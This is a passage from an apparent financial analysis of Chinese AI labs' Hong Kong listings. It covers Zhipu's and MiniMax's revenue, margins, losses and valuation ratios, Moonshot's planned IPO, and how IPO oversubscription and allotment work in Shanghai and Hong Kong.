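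Supply could still matter with a delay, if the investors who bought 40 new stocks in June and July had less to spend in the autumn. October's three IPOs were also large, while smaller ones still found buyers. An energy storage company's shares opened at more than double their IPO price on November 10. But weak demand explains more than supply does. The Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks large technology companies in Hong Kong, fell on October 8 to its lowest level in over two years. CITIC had warned in April that higher interest rates in Hong Kong were making it more expensive to borrow money to buy shares and that less money was arriving from the mainland. High prices in the first half probably encouraged companies to list, and companies held back when demand fell.

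AI companies were also a small part of the supply. Twenty companies listed under Hong Kong's rules for specialist technology companies in the first nine months, raising a combined HK$37.2 billion, less than a tenth of the total. Companies that already had shares on the mainland were expected to raise most of the money this year. A lab seeking investors in Hong Kong competes more with electronics and battery makers than with other labs.

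A narrower version of the supply argument seems stronger. Huang Lichong, an investment banker, said in the October 金融界 article that investors had paid extra for Zhipu and MiniMax because Hong Kong had so few Chinese AI labs to buy. Investors now have more AI, chip and robot companies to choose from, so they have less reason to pay extra for any of them. Huang thought Moonshot could still earn a high price if it showed that customers abroad would keep paying and that it could turn better models into profit.

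Moonshot's IPO would also be unusually large. At $5 billion, or about HK$39 billion, it would raise more than those 20 specialist technology companies combined, and about six times as much as all of Hong Kong's November listings. Some of the money would probably come from investors selling Zhipu and MiniMax, the closest substitutes. If those two stocks fell when Moonshot started taking orders, that would be better evidence for the supply argument than anything that happened in 2026.

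None of the labs has announced a delay because of the market. Moonshot's target moved from late 2026 to early 2027 as AI shares fell, which is consistent with a market-driven delay. But in early August, before the autumn postponements began, two of the Financial Times's sources already expected a 2027 listing, and Moonshot was still seeking regulators' approval.

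## What the listed labs earn and how they are valued

Zhipu and MiniMax publish their accounts, so they offer the best view of how a Chinese AI lab makes and spends money. Each had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its loss for those six months was more than twice its revenue. In early June, investors still valued the labs at several hundred times their audited annual revenue.

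### How Zhipu makes money

Until 2026 Zhipu mostly sold models that ran on its customers' own servers, which suits large companies and public institutions with sensitive data. This on-premise business brought in 533.9 million yuan in 2025 (Mo and Chen, 2026, *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*), about 74 percent of Zhipu's revenue. Customers typically paid once for a license and a project, so Zhipu had to keep finding new customers.

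Zhipu now earns most of its money from cloud access. A customer's software sends requests to a model on computers that Zhipu pays for, and Zhipu charges by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. It also sells subscriptions to programmers. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows cloud revenue of 825 million yuan, up from 29 million a year earlier. Revenue from on-premise models, which run on customers' own computers, fell by a fifth to 129 million.

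Cloud customers are less profitable than on-premise customers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for a lab are mostly computing. In the first half, Zhipu's gross margin was 24.6 percent for its cloud business and 37.9 percent for its on-premise business. Its overall gross margin fell from 50.0 to 26.4 percent in a year, even though the cloud business had improved from breaking even.

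### How MiniMax makes money

MiniMax started with consumer apps. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye let people chat with AI companions, and Hailuo AI makes videos. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. They brought in $53.1 million of the company's $79.0 million in revenue in 2025, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and 73 percent of total revenue came from outside mainland China. Caixin reported only 1.8 million paying users by September 2025, when the products averaged 27.6 million active users a month.

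MiniMax's platform for developers and businesses overtook its apps in revenue in the first half of 2026. The platform earned $73.9 million, eight times as much as a year earlier and 63 percent of the company's total, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). App revenue doubled to $42.6 million. MiniMax and Zhipu now both earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models, often to the same sort of programmer, although investors have usually thought of Zhipu as the business lab and MiniMax as the consumer lab.

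MiniMax reported a gross margin of 17.9 percent for the first half of 2026, up from 12.1 percent a year earlier. But its margin had roughly halved from the second half of 2025, when it was about 34 percent, a figure calculated by subtracting the first-half results from those for the full year, when the margin was 25.4 percent. The margin probably fell because platform customers cost more to serve than app users.

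### What the labs spend

The table's figures for Zhipu's 2025 results come from Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS 2025 Revenue Surges 132%* (2026), Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026) and Sun's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). Knowledge Atlas was Zhipu's formal English name at the time. Auditors gave the annual figures an audit but the half-year figures only a review, which is less thorough.

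| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $79.0 million | $116.6 million |
| Gross margin | 41.0% | 26.4% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 3,180 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan | $252.8 million | $296.9 million |
| Reported loss | 4,718 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan | $1,871.6 million | $358.0 million |
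| Adjusted loss | 3,182 million yuan | 1,964 million yuan | $250.9 million | $293.0 million |

Research costs account for nearly all of the labs' adjusted losses. In the first half of 2026 Zhipu spent 2.23 yuan on research for every yuan of revenue, and MiniMax spent $2.55 for every dollar. Salaries can have been only a small part of this, since MiniMax's entire wage bill, including share awards, was $68.9 million, less than a quarter of its research spending, and the proportion at Zhipu was about the same. Most of the rest presumably paid for computing power to train models. A lab's spending on computing is therefore a research cost when the lab trains a model and a cost of sales when customers use it.

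Research spending is falling relative to revenue. In 2025 it was 4.4 times revenue at Zhipu and 3.2 times at MiniMax. But MiniMax spent more on research in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its adjusted loss more than doubled from a year earlier even though its revenue nearly quadrupled.

### Why MiniMax reported a loss of $1.9 billion

MiniMax's reported loss for 2025 was almost 24 times its revenue, but $1.59 billion of the loss involved no cash. That part came from preferred shares that MiniMax had sold to private investors. Accounting rules treated these shares as debt because their holders could demand their money back in some circumstances. As the shares rose in value, the debt grew, and MiniMax recorded the increase as a loss.

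Suppose an investor pays $10 million for preferred shares that are worth $30 million a year later. The company now has a debt of $30 million on its books instead of $10 million. It records the $20 million increase as a loss, so its reported loss grows as investors value the company more highly.

MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin's pre-IPO figures. The full-year result implies another $1.36 billion loss in the last three months, as the January IPO approached and the estimated value of its shares rose. When MiniMax listed, its preferred shares converted to ordinary shares, which removed $3.6 billion of debt. The first half of 2026 includes only $31 million of these losses, from the few days before the listing.

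Zhipu had similar obligations to its investors, worth 10.1 billion yuan at the end of 2025, but they distorted its results much less. All the items Zhipu excludes from its adjusted loss came to about a third of its reported loss for 2025, compared with 87 percent at MiniMax.

#### How much cash the labs use

Adjusted losses are a better guide than reported losses to what the business costs to run, but they are not the same as cash spending. Both labs exclude from adjusted losses the cost of listing and the cost of paying staff in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stakes.

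Zhipu seems to have used roughly 3.6 billion yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, far more than its adjusted loss of 2.0 billion. Its IPO raised about 3.8 billion yuan and its bank loans grew by 1.5 billion, but its cash rose by only 1.7 billion. Some of the money it used went to acquisitions. Its prepayments, mostly for computing services, also rose from 116 million to 1.24 billion yuan, and these will appear as costs in later results.

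Neither lab is about to run out of money. In July Zhipu sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about 27.2 billion yuan), roughly seven times what its IPO raised. That would cover nearly four years of spending at the first half's rate. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and financial investments at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July from shares and bonds. Together, these would cover about five years of adjusted losses at the current rate. Both labs could decide to spend faster.

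### Price-to-sales ratios

Investors often value a profitable company by comparing its price with its profit. This does not work for a lab that makes a loss, so they use the price-to-sales ratio, which is a company's total value divided by its yearly revenue. A company worth $1 billion with $500 million in yearly revenue has a ratio of 2.

In early June Moonshot was seeking money at a valuation of $30 billion, and its annualized recurring revenue that month was $300 million:

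$30 billion ÷ $0.3 billion = 100

Sun gives market values for the two listed labs at noon on June 5, a day on which both stocks fell sharply. MiniMax was worth HK$180.3 billion, or about $23.0 billion, and Zhipu HK$579.6 billion, or about 502.5 billion yuan. Dividing by audited revenue for 2025 gives:

MiniMax: $23.0 billion ÷ $0.079 billion ≈ 291

Zhipu: 502.5 billion yuan ÷ 0.724 billion yuan ≈ 694

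Moonshot's valuation looks low beside these only because its ratio uses annualized recurring revenue instead of audited 2025 revenue. The audited revenue was earned, on average, almost a year before June 2026. Annualized recurring revenue is the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve, on the assumption that the next eleven months will match it. For a company growing this fast, the two figures can differ by a factor of four.

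MiniMax had annualized recurring revenue of more than $150 million in February, according to asiabits' *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses*. Sun reports that the figure doubled in the two months before the company's update in May. If it doubled from about February's level, it reached roughly $300 million, the same as Moonshot's. That estimate fits the $116.6 million that MiniMax took in from January to June.

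Analysts expected Zhipu's revenue to reach 5 billion yuan in 2026, according to Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, which drew on J.P. Morgan. Zhipu would need more than 4 billion yuan of that in the second half, over four times its first-half revenue.

| Measure of revenue | Moonshot at $30 billion | MiniMax at $23.0 billion | Zhipu at 502.5 billion yuan |
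|---|---|---|---|
| Audited revenue for 2025 | No public accounts | 291 | 694 |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | No public accounts | 139 | 338 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | No public accounts | 99 | 263 |
| Latest known month, times twelve | 100 | About 77 (estimate) | – |
| Analysts' forecast for 2026 | – | – | 100 |

Zhipu's ratio is 694 or 100 at the same share price, depending on which revenue figure an investor uses, so the choice can support either a claim that the shares are a bubble or a pitch to sell them. Revenue for the twelve months to June seems the fairest basis for the listed labs because it is recent and involves no forecast. The closest comparison for Moonshot is MiniMax's estimated ratio of 77. On that basis, Moonshot was asking for about a third more per dollar of revenue than the stock market was paying for MiniMax.

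The gap soon widened. MiniMax sold new shares in July at HK$268 each, which valued the company at about $11.9 billion, or some 40 times the same estimated revenue. Moonshot closed its private round that month at $35 billion, or 117 times June's revenue. Kimi K3's success justifies some of the difference, because Moonshot's sales had jumped by the time the round closed. But one of the two valuations was probably wrong, and private investors who overpay may not find out until the IPO.

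Revenue also explains little of the difference in value between the two listed labs. Each was worth a little over HK$50 billion at its IPO price in January. Zhipu's first-half revenue was about $142 million, only a fifth more than MiniMax's, yet at the prices at which the two labs sold new shares in July, Zhipu was worth nearly eight times as much. Sun suggests that investors saw Zhipu, with its business customers and coding models, as a Chinese Anthropic. But MiniMax's August results weaken that distinction, because most of its revenue also came from developers and businesses.

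### What a ratio of 100 requires

A buyer at 100 times revenue is paying for growth that has not happened yet. How much growth depends on a few assumptions. Suppose that:

- the buyer wants an ordinary return of 10 percent a year for five years
- the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares
- by the fifth year it keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit
- investors then pay 25 times yearly profit for it, a generous price for a company whose fastest growth is probably over

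For Moonshot at $30 billion, the calculation has three steps:

1. To return 10 percent a year, the company must be worth $30 billion × 1.1⁵ ≈ $48.3 billion after five years.
2. At 25 times profit and a 20 percent margin, it will be worth 25 × 0.2 = 5 times its revenue.
3. It therefore needs yearly revenue of $48.3 billion ÷ 5 ≈ $9.7 billion, or 32 times its revenue in June.

Since 2 multiplied by itself five times is 32, revenue has to double every year for five years. If the final profit margin is different, so is the growth:

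| Profit margin in the fifth year | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19.3 billion | 130% |
| 20% | $9.7 billion | 100% |
| 30% | $6.4 billion | 85% |

Even if a company met these numbers, its shareholders would earn only an ordinary return, which they might hope to get from a broad stock fund at much less risk. The numbers also understate the growth needed because they assume the company issues no new shares. In July alone, MiniMax increased its number of shares by 11 percent and Zhipu by 4 percent. If a lab's share count grew 5 percent a year and the money it raised only covered losses, revenue would have to grow about 110 percent a year instead of 100 for the same return.

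The choice of revenue measure matters less here, because the sales a lab needs in five years depend on today's price. At its June 5 value, Zhipu would need about 162 billion yuan (some $24 billion) of yearly revenue under the same assumptions, whether an investor calculates its ratio as 694 or 100. A higher starting revenue only means that the company needs less growth to reach that level.

Doubling revenue every year is hard but possible for companies this small. Zhipu's revenue rose from 57 million yuan in 2022 to 724 million in 2025, more than doubling each year, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). It then grew fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, though. Going from $5 billion to $10 billion takes far more new customers than going from $50 million to $100 million.

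The profit margin looks harder to reach than the revenue. If Moonshot had Zhipu's current gross margin of about 26 percent, a 20 percent profit margin would leave only 6 percent of its $9.7 billion revenue, or roughly $600 million, for research, sales, administration and tax. MiniMax was already spending at that yearly rate on research alone in the first half of 2026, though it had only a small fraction of that revenue. A gross margin of 60 percent would leave nearly $4 billion, which seems a more realistic budget for a leading lab. Neither listed lab is close to that gross margin, and the overall margins of both have been falling.

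### Why investors may be right to pay so much

Demand for Chinese models is growing quickly, including abroad. Gordon reported that in one week of July they handled 57 percent of the tokens US companies used on the OpenRouter marketplace. The share in the wider economy is surely lower, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around. US policy has added to this demand. Days before Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, American officials briefly cut off some foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models. A company in Singapore or India now has a reason to pay for a supplier that Washington cannot cut off, even if the American model is better.

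Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in March that the company had raised the price of model access by 83 percent in the first quarter and that usage had still risen by 400 percent, according to Sun. By the end of August, Zhipu said its average price had risen about 101 percent since January, with more than 40 times the usage. It also reported that the cost of producing a token had fallen by 80 percent.

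These figures are hard to reconcile with the accounts. Zhipu's cloud gross margin was 18.9 percent in 2025. If it had doubled the price of every token and cut the cost by 80 percent, the margin should have risen above 90 percent, but it was 24.6 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of the price and cost changes may have come after June, and the cost saving may apply only to Zhipu's newest systems. Much of the extra usage may also have been free or heavily discounted. The margin for the second half of 2026 will be a much better test of Zhipu's pricing power than its price list. J.P. Morgan's forecast of an adjusted profit by 2028 assumes that things go well.

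Investors pay a premium for Zhipu and MiniMax shares because few listed companies focus on large models. An investment manager at Fosun Asset Management told Caixin that most large models belong to big technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose shares depend mainly on other businesses. This scarcity does not make the labs worth more, and the premium could shrink if Moonshot lists.

Rough estimates of the market can make almost any price look reasonable. Zhipu estimates that the world spends about $500 billion a year on software development, though it warned shareholders not to rely unduly on that figure. The $24 billion of revenue needed to justify its June share price would be about 5 percent of that spending. Even if the estimate is right, customers will pay a lab only a fraction of what they now pay programmers if several other labs offer to do the same work for less.

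### Why the prices may be too high

Price competition is already severe. DeepSeek charges about a fifth as much as Zhipu for output from its leading model, and Sun says it is still cutting prices sharply. Zhipu also undercuts its own models. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2, then about two months old, at a tenth of the price. The price of any given level of ability is falling fast, but Zhipu's average price can still rise while customers move to better models.

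Free models limit what a lab can charge. A company that downloads an open model pays only for "GPUs and energy," Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of the AI measurement firm Larridin, told Gordon. The lab that trained the model has to recover its research costs from customers who could, in principle, buy the same model from a cloud provider that has no such costs. Many will still pay the lab for convenience, speed or early access. But if the lab's price rises too far above the cost of running the model, they can switch to another provider and keep using the same model.

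Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts thought Chinese AI was moving from its "DeepSeek moment" to a "Zhipu moment," with open models nearing the performance of the best closed ones. BlackRock cautioned that wide adoption of cheap AI need not bring profits. These views are compatible, and the labs' accounts so far support both.

A lab's lead over its rivals does not last long. On June 22 Zhipu's new model ranked second in the world at one kind of web programming, behind Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion, according to Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*. That was about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Less than four weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Zhipu's shares fell 40 percent in two days. Zhipu had not lost its customers in those two days, but investors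 had apparently valued the company as though it would keep its position for years.

Keeping up with the leading models is expensive. Zhipu counted six versions of its main model in about 11 months, so each had roughly two months to earn back its cost before the next one replaced it. Chu Yen-Min, chairman of KGI Investment Advisory, warned in Caixin's February article that rapid technical change could quickly make companies like these obsolete, and that investors had no good method for valuing them. CITIC Securities valued MiniMax at 30 times expected 2026 sales by comparing it with OpenAI and Anthropic, which put it well below the market price at the time. Even after MiniMax's market value fell to $11.9 billion in July, the company would need about $400 million of revenue in 2026 to be worth 30 times sales, so its second-half revenue would have to be more than double its first-half revenue.

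Moonshot faces the same problem. Much of the rise in its valuation, from $30 billion in June to $50 billion in October, came after the release of K3. If Moonshot lists in the first quarter of 2027 as planned, K3 will be six to eight months old, and buyers will have to judge whether the company's next model can bring in enough revenue to justify the price.

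## How retail demand is counted

Press reports usually measure public demand for an IPO by its oversubscription, the number of shares investors order for each one on offer. When the AI chip designer Enflame took orders around the start of September, it drew orders for 6,109 times the shares available online, according to a Reuters story in The Standard (2026). The online portion, which is the part open to retail investors, began at 6.89 million shares, about 16 percent of the 43 million Enflame was selling.

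The orders behind the multiple of 6,109 were worth about 6 trillion yuan (some $880 billion) at the IPO price. They came from more than 7 million accounts, none of which had to put down any money. The multiple doesn't measure how many people wanted each share or whether they could pay for what they ordered.

### The Shanghai lottery

A company listing on the STAR Market divides its shares among three groups. Strategic investors, such as pension funds and suppliers, agree beforehand to buy a fixed amount. Of the rest, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's underwriting rules initially give at least 70 percent to other institutions, or 80 percent if the company has no profits or more than 400 million shares. Retail investors compete for what remains in a lottery. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's rules for online offerings, revised in March 2025, set out the steps:

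1. **Qualifying.** An investor must have held at least 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) of Shanghai-listed shares on average over 20 trading days, ending two trading days before the order date. For a STAR Market IPO, the investor must also have permission to trade on that board, which has its own wealth and experience test.
2. **Counting lots.** Every 5,000 yuan of those shares entitles the investor to apply for one lot of 500 new shares. No order may exceed one-thousandth of the online portion.
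3. **Ordering.** The investor orders at the fixed IPO price and cannot withdraw. A person with several accounts can still place only one order.
4. **Drawing.** The exchange gives every lot a number. The next trading day, the company and its banks draw the winning endings in front of a notary.
5. **Paying.** Winners need the money in their accounts by the end of the second trading day after the order.

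The exchange doesn't require a deposit, but it limits how many shares people can order based on the shares they already hold. Winners who fail to pay lose the shares, and those who fail to pay three times in 12 months cannot enter another online offering for about six months. An investor who expects new shares to rise therefore has little reason to skip an IPO, whatever they think of the company. Kevin Chen, a 35-year-old who applied for CXMT's shares in July, told Liu that winning an allocation on the mainland usually means making money.

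When retail demand is high, the company moves some shares from institutions to the public. On the STAR Market, it moves 5 percent of the offering, excluding strategic investors' shares, if retail orders exceed 50 times the online portion, and 10 percent if they exceed 100 times. Enflame's retail orders were roughly 6,000 times the online portion, which therefore grew from 20 to 30 percent of the shares left after the strategic placement. It would have grown by the same amount at 101 times. On Shanghai's main board, companies move 40 percent above 100 times.

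#### What limits the multiple

In small IPOs, the cap on orders can limit the subscription multiple. If nobody can order more than a thousandth of the online portion, the multiple cannot exceed the number of applicants divided by 1,000. Unitree had 9.7846 million applicants in August, according to 重庆商报's *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* (2026), so its ceiling was about 9,785 times. The actual multiple was 8,288.82, so nearly everyone must have applied for the maximum, which was only 12 lots and required holding 60,000 yuan of Shanghai shares.

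For Unitree and Enflame, the multiple mostly measures how many accounts applied. Someone who badly wanted Unitree shares and someone who applied out of habit would both have ordered 12 lots.

Institutions also order shares without paying first. Unitree reported in China Securities Journal (2026) that institutions bid for 2,760.67 times the shares initially available to them. They must pay for the shares they win, but their multiple is no better than the retail one as a measure of the money available to buy shares.

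### From a multiple to a chance of winning

The chance that a single lot wins is the number of shares available divided by the number ordered, which is one divided by the multiple. Before any shares moved from institutions, the chances were:

CXMT: 1 ÷ 243.93 ≈ 0.41%, or 1 in 244

Unitree: 1 ÷ 8,288.82 ≈ 0.012%, or 1 in 8,289

Before the reallocation, a CXMT lot was about 34 times as likely to win as a Unitree lot. The reallocation raised the win rates to 0.471 percent for CXMT and 0.018 percent for Unitree. The gap narrowed to 26 times because the extra shares enlarged Unitree's online portion by half and CXMT's by only 15 percent. The multiple of 212 in some July headlines is one divided by CXMT's final rate. CXMT's figures from before and after the reallocation describe the same orders.

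These rates are the chance that a single lot wins, though people often mistake them for the chance that an applicant wins. Unitree's rate was 0.018 percent, so an investor who applied for all 12 lots allowed had a chance of roughly 1 in 460. Unitree had 19,414 winning lots for its 9.78 million accounts, or about 20 per 10,000. Gasgoo's *Making 200,000 Yuan on a Single Winning Lot?* (2026) misread the rate as fewer than two winners per 10,000 accounts.

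The difference is much greater for CXMT, because investors could apply for many more lots. Its cap was 3,349,000 shares, or 6,698 lots, according to the company's notice in China Securities Journal (2026). The average account applied for about 173 lots. CXMT had 7.7 million winning lots for 9.43 million accounts, an average of 0.82 lots each, compared with 0.002 for Unitree. The average account therefore won about 400 times as many lots in CXMT's offering as in Unitree's, although the allotment rate was only 26 times as high.

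Investors with large shareholdings did best. The winning numbers in CXMT's results notice included every number ending in 188, 438, 688 or 938. These endings are 250 apart, and the exchange gives the lots in each order consecutive numbers, so anyone who applied for 250 lots was certain to win at least one. Applying for that many required holding 1.25 million yuan (about $184,000) of Shanghai shares.

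Liu interviewed Luo Yi, a 60-year-old investor from Sichuan who applied for 86,000 shares but admitted knowing little about chips. Luo's account manager had said that such a large offering could have a higher allotment rate than most. Luo's order of 172 lots, almost exactly the average, had about a 70 percent chance of winning something and required holding at least 860,000 yuan of Shanghai shares. If Luo had applied for Unitree, the chance would have been 1 in 460, the same as for someone with 60,000 yuan.

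### Applying in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, an applicant's existing shareholdings don't matter, but the application must be backed by money, much of which brokers lend. If a broker lends nine-tenths of the application, an investor with HK$10,000 can order HK$100,000 of shares, and the whole order counts toward the multiple. If every applicant borrowed like this, the multiple would be ten times as high as if they had used only their savings. Applicants in a popular IPO receive only a small part of what they order, so they soon repay most of the loan and the main cost is a few days' interest.

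Single orders can also be far larger than in Shanghai, because one applicant may order up to half of the initial public portion. The exchange splits that portion into two equal pools, one for applications of up to HK$5 million and one for larger applications. The company and its banks then publish how many shares each size of application receives. They usually try to spread the shares widely, so small applications tend to receive a higher percentage of the shares they order. Because the allotment rate varies with application size, there is no single rate to compare with Shanghai's.

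In August 2025, the Hong Kong exchange revised how companies divide shares between institutions and the public. A company can start the public portion at 5 percent of the offering and raise it to 15 percent when public orders reach 15 times the shares initially set aside for the public, 25 percent at 50 times and 35 percent at 100 times, or it can fix the portion in advance at between 10 and 60 percent. For specialist technology companies listing under Chapter 18C, the public portion also starts at 5 percent but rises to 10 percent at 10 times and 20 percent at 50 times.

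Because the public portion starts so small, a moderate sum in orders can produce a very large multiple. Lightelligence, a Shanghai company that makes optical parts for moving data inside AI systems, raised about HK$2.5 billion in April. Cornerstone investors took more than 71 percent of the offering, and the public ordered 5,784.7 times its portion, according to *This AI IPO surged 400% on its Hong Kong stock market debut* (Kumar, 2026). At 5 percent of the offering, that portion would have started at about HK$125 million (some $16 million).

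Reuters reported that Biren drew public orders for about 2,348 times the shares available to the public, and institutional orders for nearly 26 times those available to institutions. If Biren initially set aside 5 percent of the offering for the public, institutions had 19 times as many shares to order. The public's orders were then worth only about five times as much as the institutions', although the public multiple was 90 times as high. On the same assumption, the public ordered around HK$650 billion of shares, or an average of up to HK$1.6 million for each of Biren's 400,000-odd applicants. Few private investors have that much cash available, so they presumably borrowed most of it.

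| Company | Market | Times oversubscribed | Final allotment rate | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | Hong Kong | About 2,348 | Varies with order size | More than 400,000 |
| Lightelligence | Hong Kong | 5,784.7 | Varies with order size | – |
| CXMT | Shanghai | 243.93 | 0.471% | 9.43 million |
| Unitree | Shanghai | 8,288.82 | 0.018% | 9.78 million |
| Enflame | Shanghai | 6,109 | 0.025% | More than 7 million |

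The Hong Kong multiples are similar to Enflame's and Unitree's but come from a different process. Biren reached 2,348 times with fewer than a twentieth as many applicants as Unitree, which would be impossible under Shanghai's cap. The multiples are therefore a poor guide to whether investors were keener in Hong Kong or Shanghai.

### Was CXMT's low multiple a sign of caution?

CXMT has by far the lowest multiple in the table. Reuters interpreted this as investor caution while technology shares were falling, but the multiple is weak evidence about the applicants.

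CXMT was selling far more than the others, with 6.69 billion shares at 8.66 yuan each, for a total of 57.9 billion yuan (CXMT, 2026). An over-allotment option, which lets the banks sell up to 15 percent more shares, could raise the total to 66.6 billion yuan (about $9.8 billion). Even without that option, the total is more than a quarter of what all mainland IPOs raised in the first eleven months of the year.

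Retail investors also received an unusually large part of the offering. The online portion would have been about 669 million shares, but strategic investors took only half of what CXMT had set aside for them, and the company moved the other 1.68 billion shares to the public. The banks then added 1 billion shares under the over-allotment option. CXMT calculated its oversubscription multiple using the resulting 3.35 billion shares. The same orders would have been about 1,220 times the original 669 million.

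| | CXMT | Unitree | Enflame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online portion before reallocation | 29.0 billion yuan | 0.98 billion yuan | 0.98 billion yuan |
| Value of online orders | 7.1 trillion yuan | 8.1 trillion yuan | 6.0 trillion yuan |
| Average order per account | 173 lots | 11 lots | 12 lots at most |
| Price of one lot | 4,330 yuan | 75,400 yuan | 71,090 yuan |
| Due from online winners | 33.4 billion yuan | 1.5 billion yuan | 1.5 billion yuan |

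CXMT's orders were similar in value to the other two companies', even though its multiple was 25 to 34 times lower. CXMT could not have matched their multiples. Its applicants would have needed to hold at least 205 trillion yuan of Shanghai shares, more than the whole exchange is worth, to qualify for enough lots to reach Enflame's multiple of 6,109.

The value of orders is also a flawed measure, because a high share price inflates it. A holding of 5,000 yuan entitles an investor to order one lot at any price, so it supports an order of 75,400 yuan for Unitree but only 4,330 yuan for CXMT. A high share price can also raise the multiple. If CXMT had divided itself into fewer shares and sold them at Unitree's price, it would have had about one-seventeenth as many lots to offer, while many applicants could still have ordered as many lots as before. Its multiple could have run into the thousands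 with no change in demand. A lab that lists in Shanghai will have some control over its headline figure through the number of shares it divides itself into.

The number of accounts that apply is harder to distort. CXMT drew applications from 9.43 million accounts, a STAR Market record until Unitree beat it by less than 4 percent the next month. This is evidence against the idea that retail investors held back from CXMT, but it is only weak evidence of enthusiasm, since applying was free.

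Strategic investors took only half of their allocation, probably because they had set their budgets for a smaller offering before the IPO price turned out to be higher. They put in 14.4 billion yuan, almost exactly half of the 29.5 billion that CXMT had originally planned to raise. Their decision would otherwise be better evidence of caution, since they had to pay in advance. The other institutions ordered so much that CXMT filled only 0.18 percent of their orders, a lower rate than retail investors got.

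### The cash CXMT's winners had to find

Each winning lot cost 4,330 yuan (about $640), and CXMT's 7,702,207 winning lots came to 33.35 billion yuan (about $4.9 billion). Winners needed the money in their accounts by the end of Monday, July 20. Institutions had to pay another 18.8 billion yuan that afternoon. Unitree's winners owed only about 1.5 billion yuan in total, despite the far higher multiple.

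Caixin's *ChangXin IPO Tests China's Market Liquidity After Drawing Heavy Retail Demand* (2026) reported that CXMT had the year's highest retail allotment rate on the mainland, and that the sale would tie up tens of billions of yuan of retail investors' money. A high allotment rate is good for applicants, but more of them have to pay. Caixin saw the offering as an example of how a large listing can strain the market in the short term, and noted that mainland shares fell broadly on July 16, the day investors placed their orders.

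The payments cannot have caused Thursday's fall, because retail investors did not yet know whether they had won. Some may have sold other shares to prepare for paying. The exchange had finished counting their holdings on Tuesday, so they could sell on Wednesday or Thursday without losing any lots. But the sums were small for most applicants. To order as much as they did, applicants must together have held at least 8.2 trillion yuan of Shanghai shares, and the winners owed about 0.4 percent of that. The average account could expect to pay around 3,500 yuan.

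CXMT's offering may still have made a weak week worse. Prices depend on the investors who are trading at the time, and about 52 billion yuan leaving accounts on one day could have mattered when buyers were already scarce. Retail investors who won shares had their money tied up for only a week, since they could sell from July 27.

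## First-day price jumps and who gains from them

Investors who won CXMT shares in the July lottery paid 8.66 yuan for each one. When trading opened on July 27, buyers on the exchange paid 49.50 yuan for the same share, according to Gasgoo's *CXMT Share Price Soars, Becoming Top A-Share Stock* (2026). The first-day gain measures this gap at the end of the day:

first-day gain = (closing price − IPO price) ÷ IPO price

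CXMT closed its first day of trading at 49 yuan, about 466 percent above its IPO price of 8.66 yuan. Only people who bought in the IPO earned that gain. Someone who bought at the opening price and held until the close lost 1 percent.

### Shanghai and Hong Kong compared

| Company | Exchange | First day of trading | Gain at the close | Highest gain that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaX | Shanghai | December 2025 | 693% | – |
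| Moore Threads | Shanghai | December 2025 | About 400% | – |
| CXMT | Shanghai | July 27, 2026 | 466% | 535% |
| Unitree | Shanghai | August 19, 2026 | 460% | 629% |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong | January 9, 2026 | 109% | – |
| Biren | Hong Kong | January 2, 2026 | 76% | 119% |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong | January 8, 2026 | 13% | – |

The chip designers make the fairest comparison, because Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads sell similar products and listed within a month of one another. MetaX and Moore Threads, which listed in Shanghai, each gained at least five times as much as Biren did in Hong Kong, so the exchange seems to matter more than the business. *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) gives the figures for Biren and MetaX, and *How Chinese Chipmakers Are Igniting a New IPO Supercycle* (Liimatainen, 2025) gives a rounder figure for Moore Threads. The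 Star's *MiniMax shares double in IPO debut* gives the gains for the two AI labs.

Biren's gain was large for Hong Kong, where IPOs of at least $700 million rose by a weighted average of nearly 23 percent on their first day from 2020 to 2025. The gains of CXMT and Unitree were ordinary for the STAR Market. 重庆商报 reported that new listings had gained an average of 466.61 percent on that market in 2026 by mid-August, and 276 percent across all mainland exchanges. Unitree's 460 percent gain looked exceptional when Reuters compared it with a three-year average of 226 percent for new Chinese stocks.

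Hong Kong has had jumps of this size too. Kumar reported that Lightelligence, which makes optical parts, rose 400 percent there in April. But Hong Kong IPOs often fall on their first day, as all three in October did.

#### Unitree's two gains

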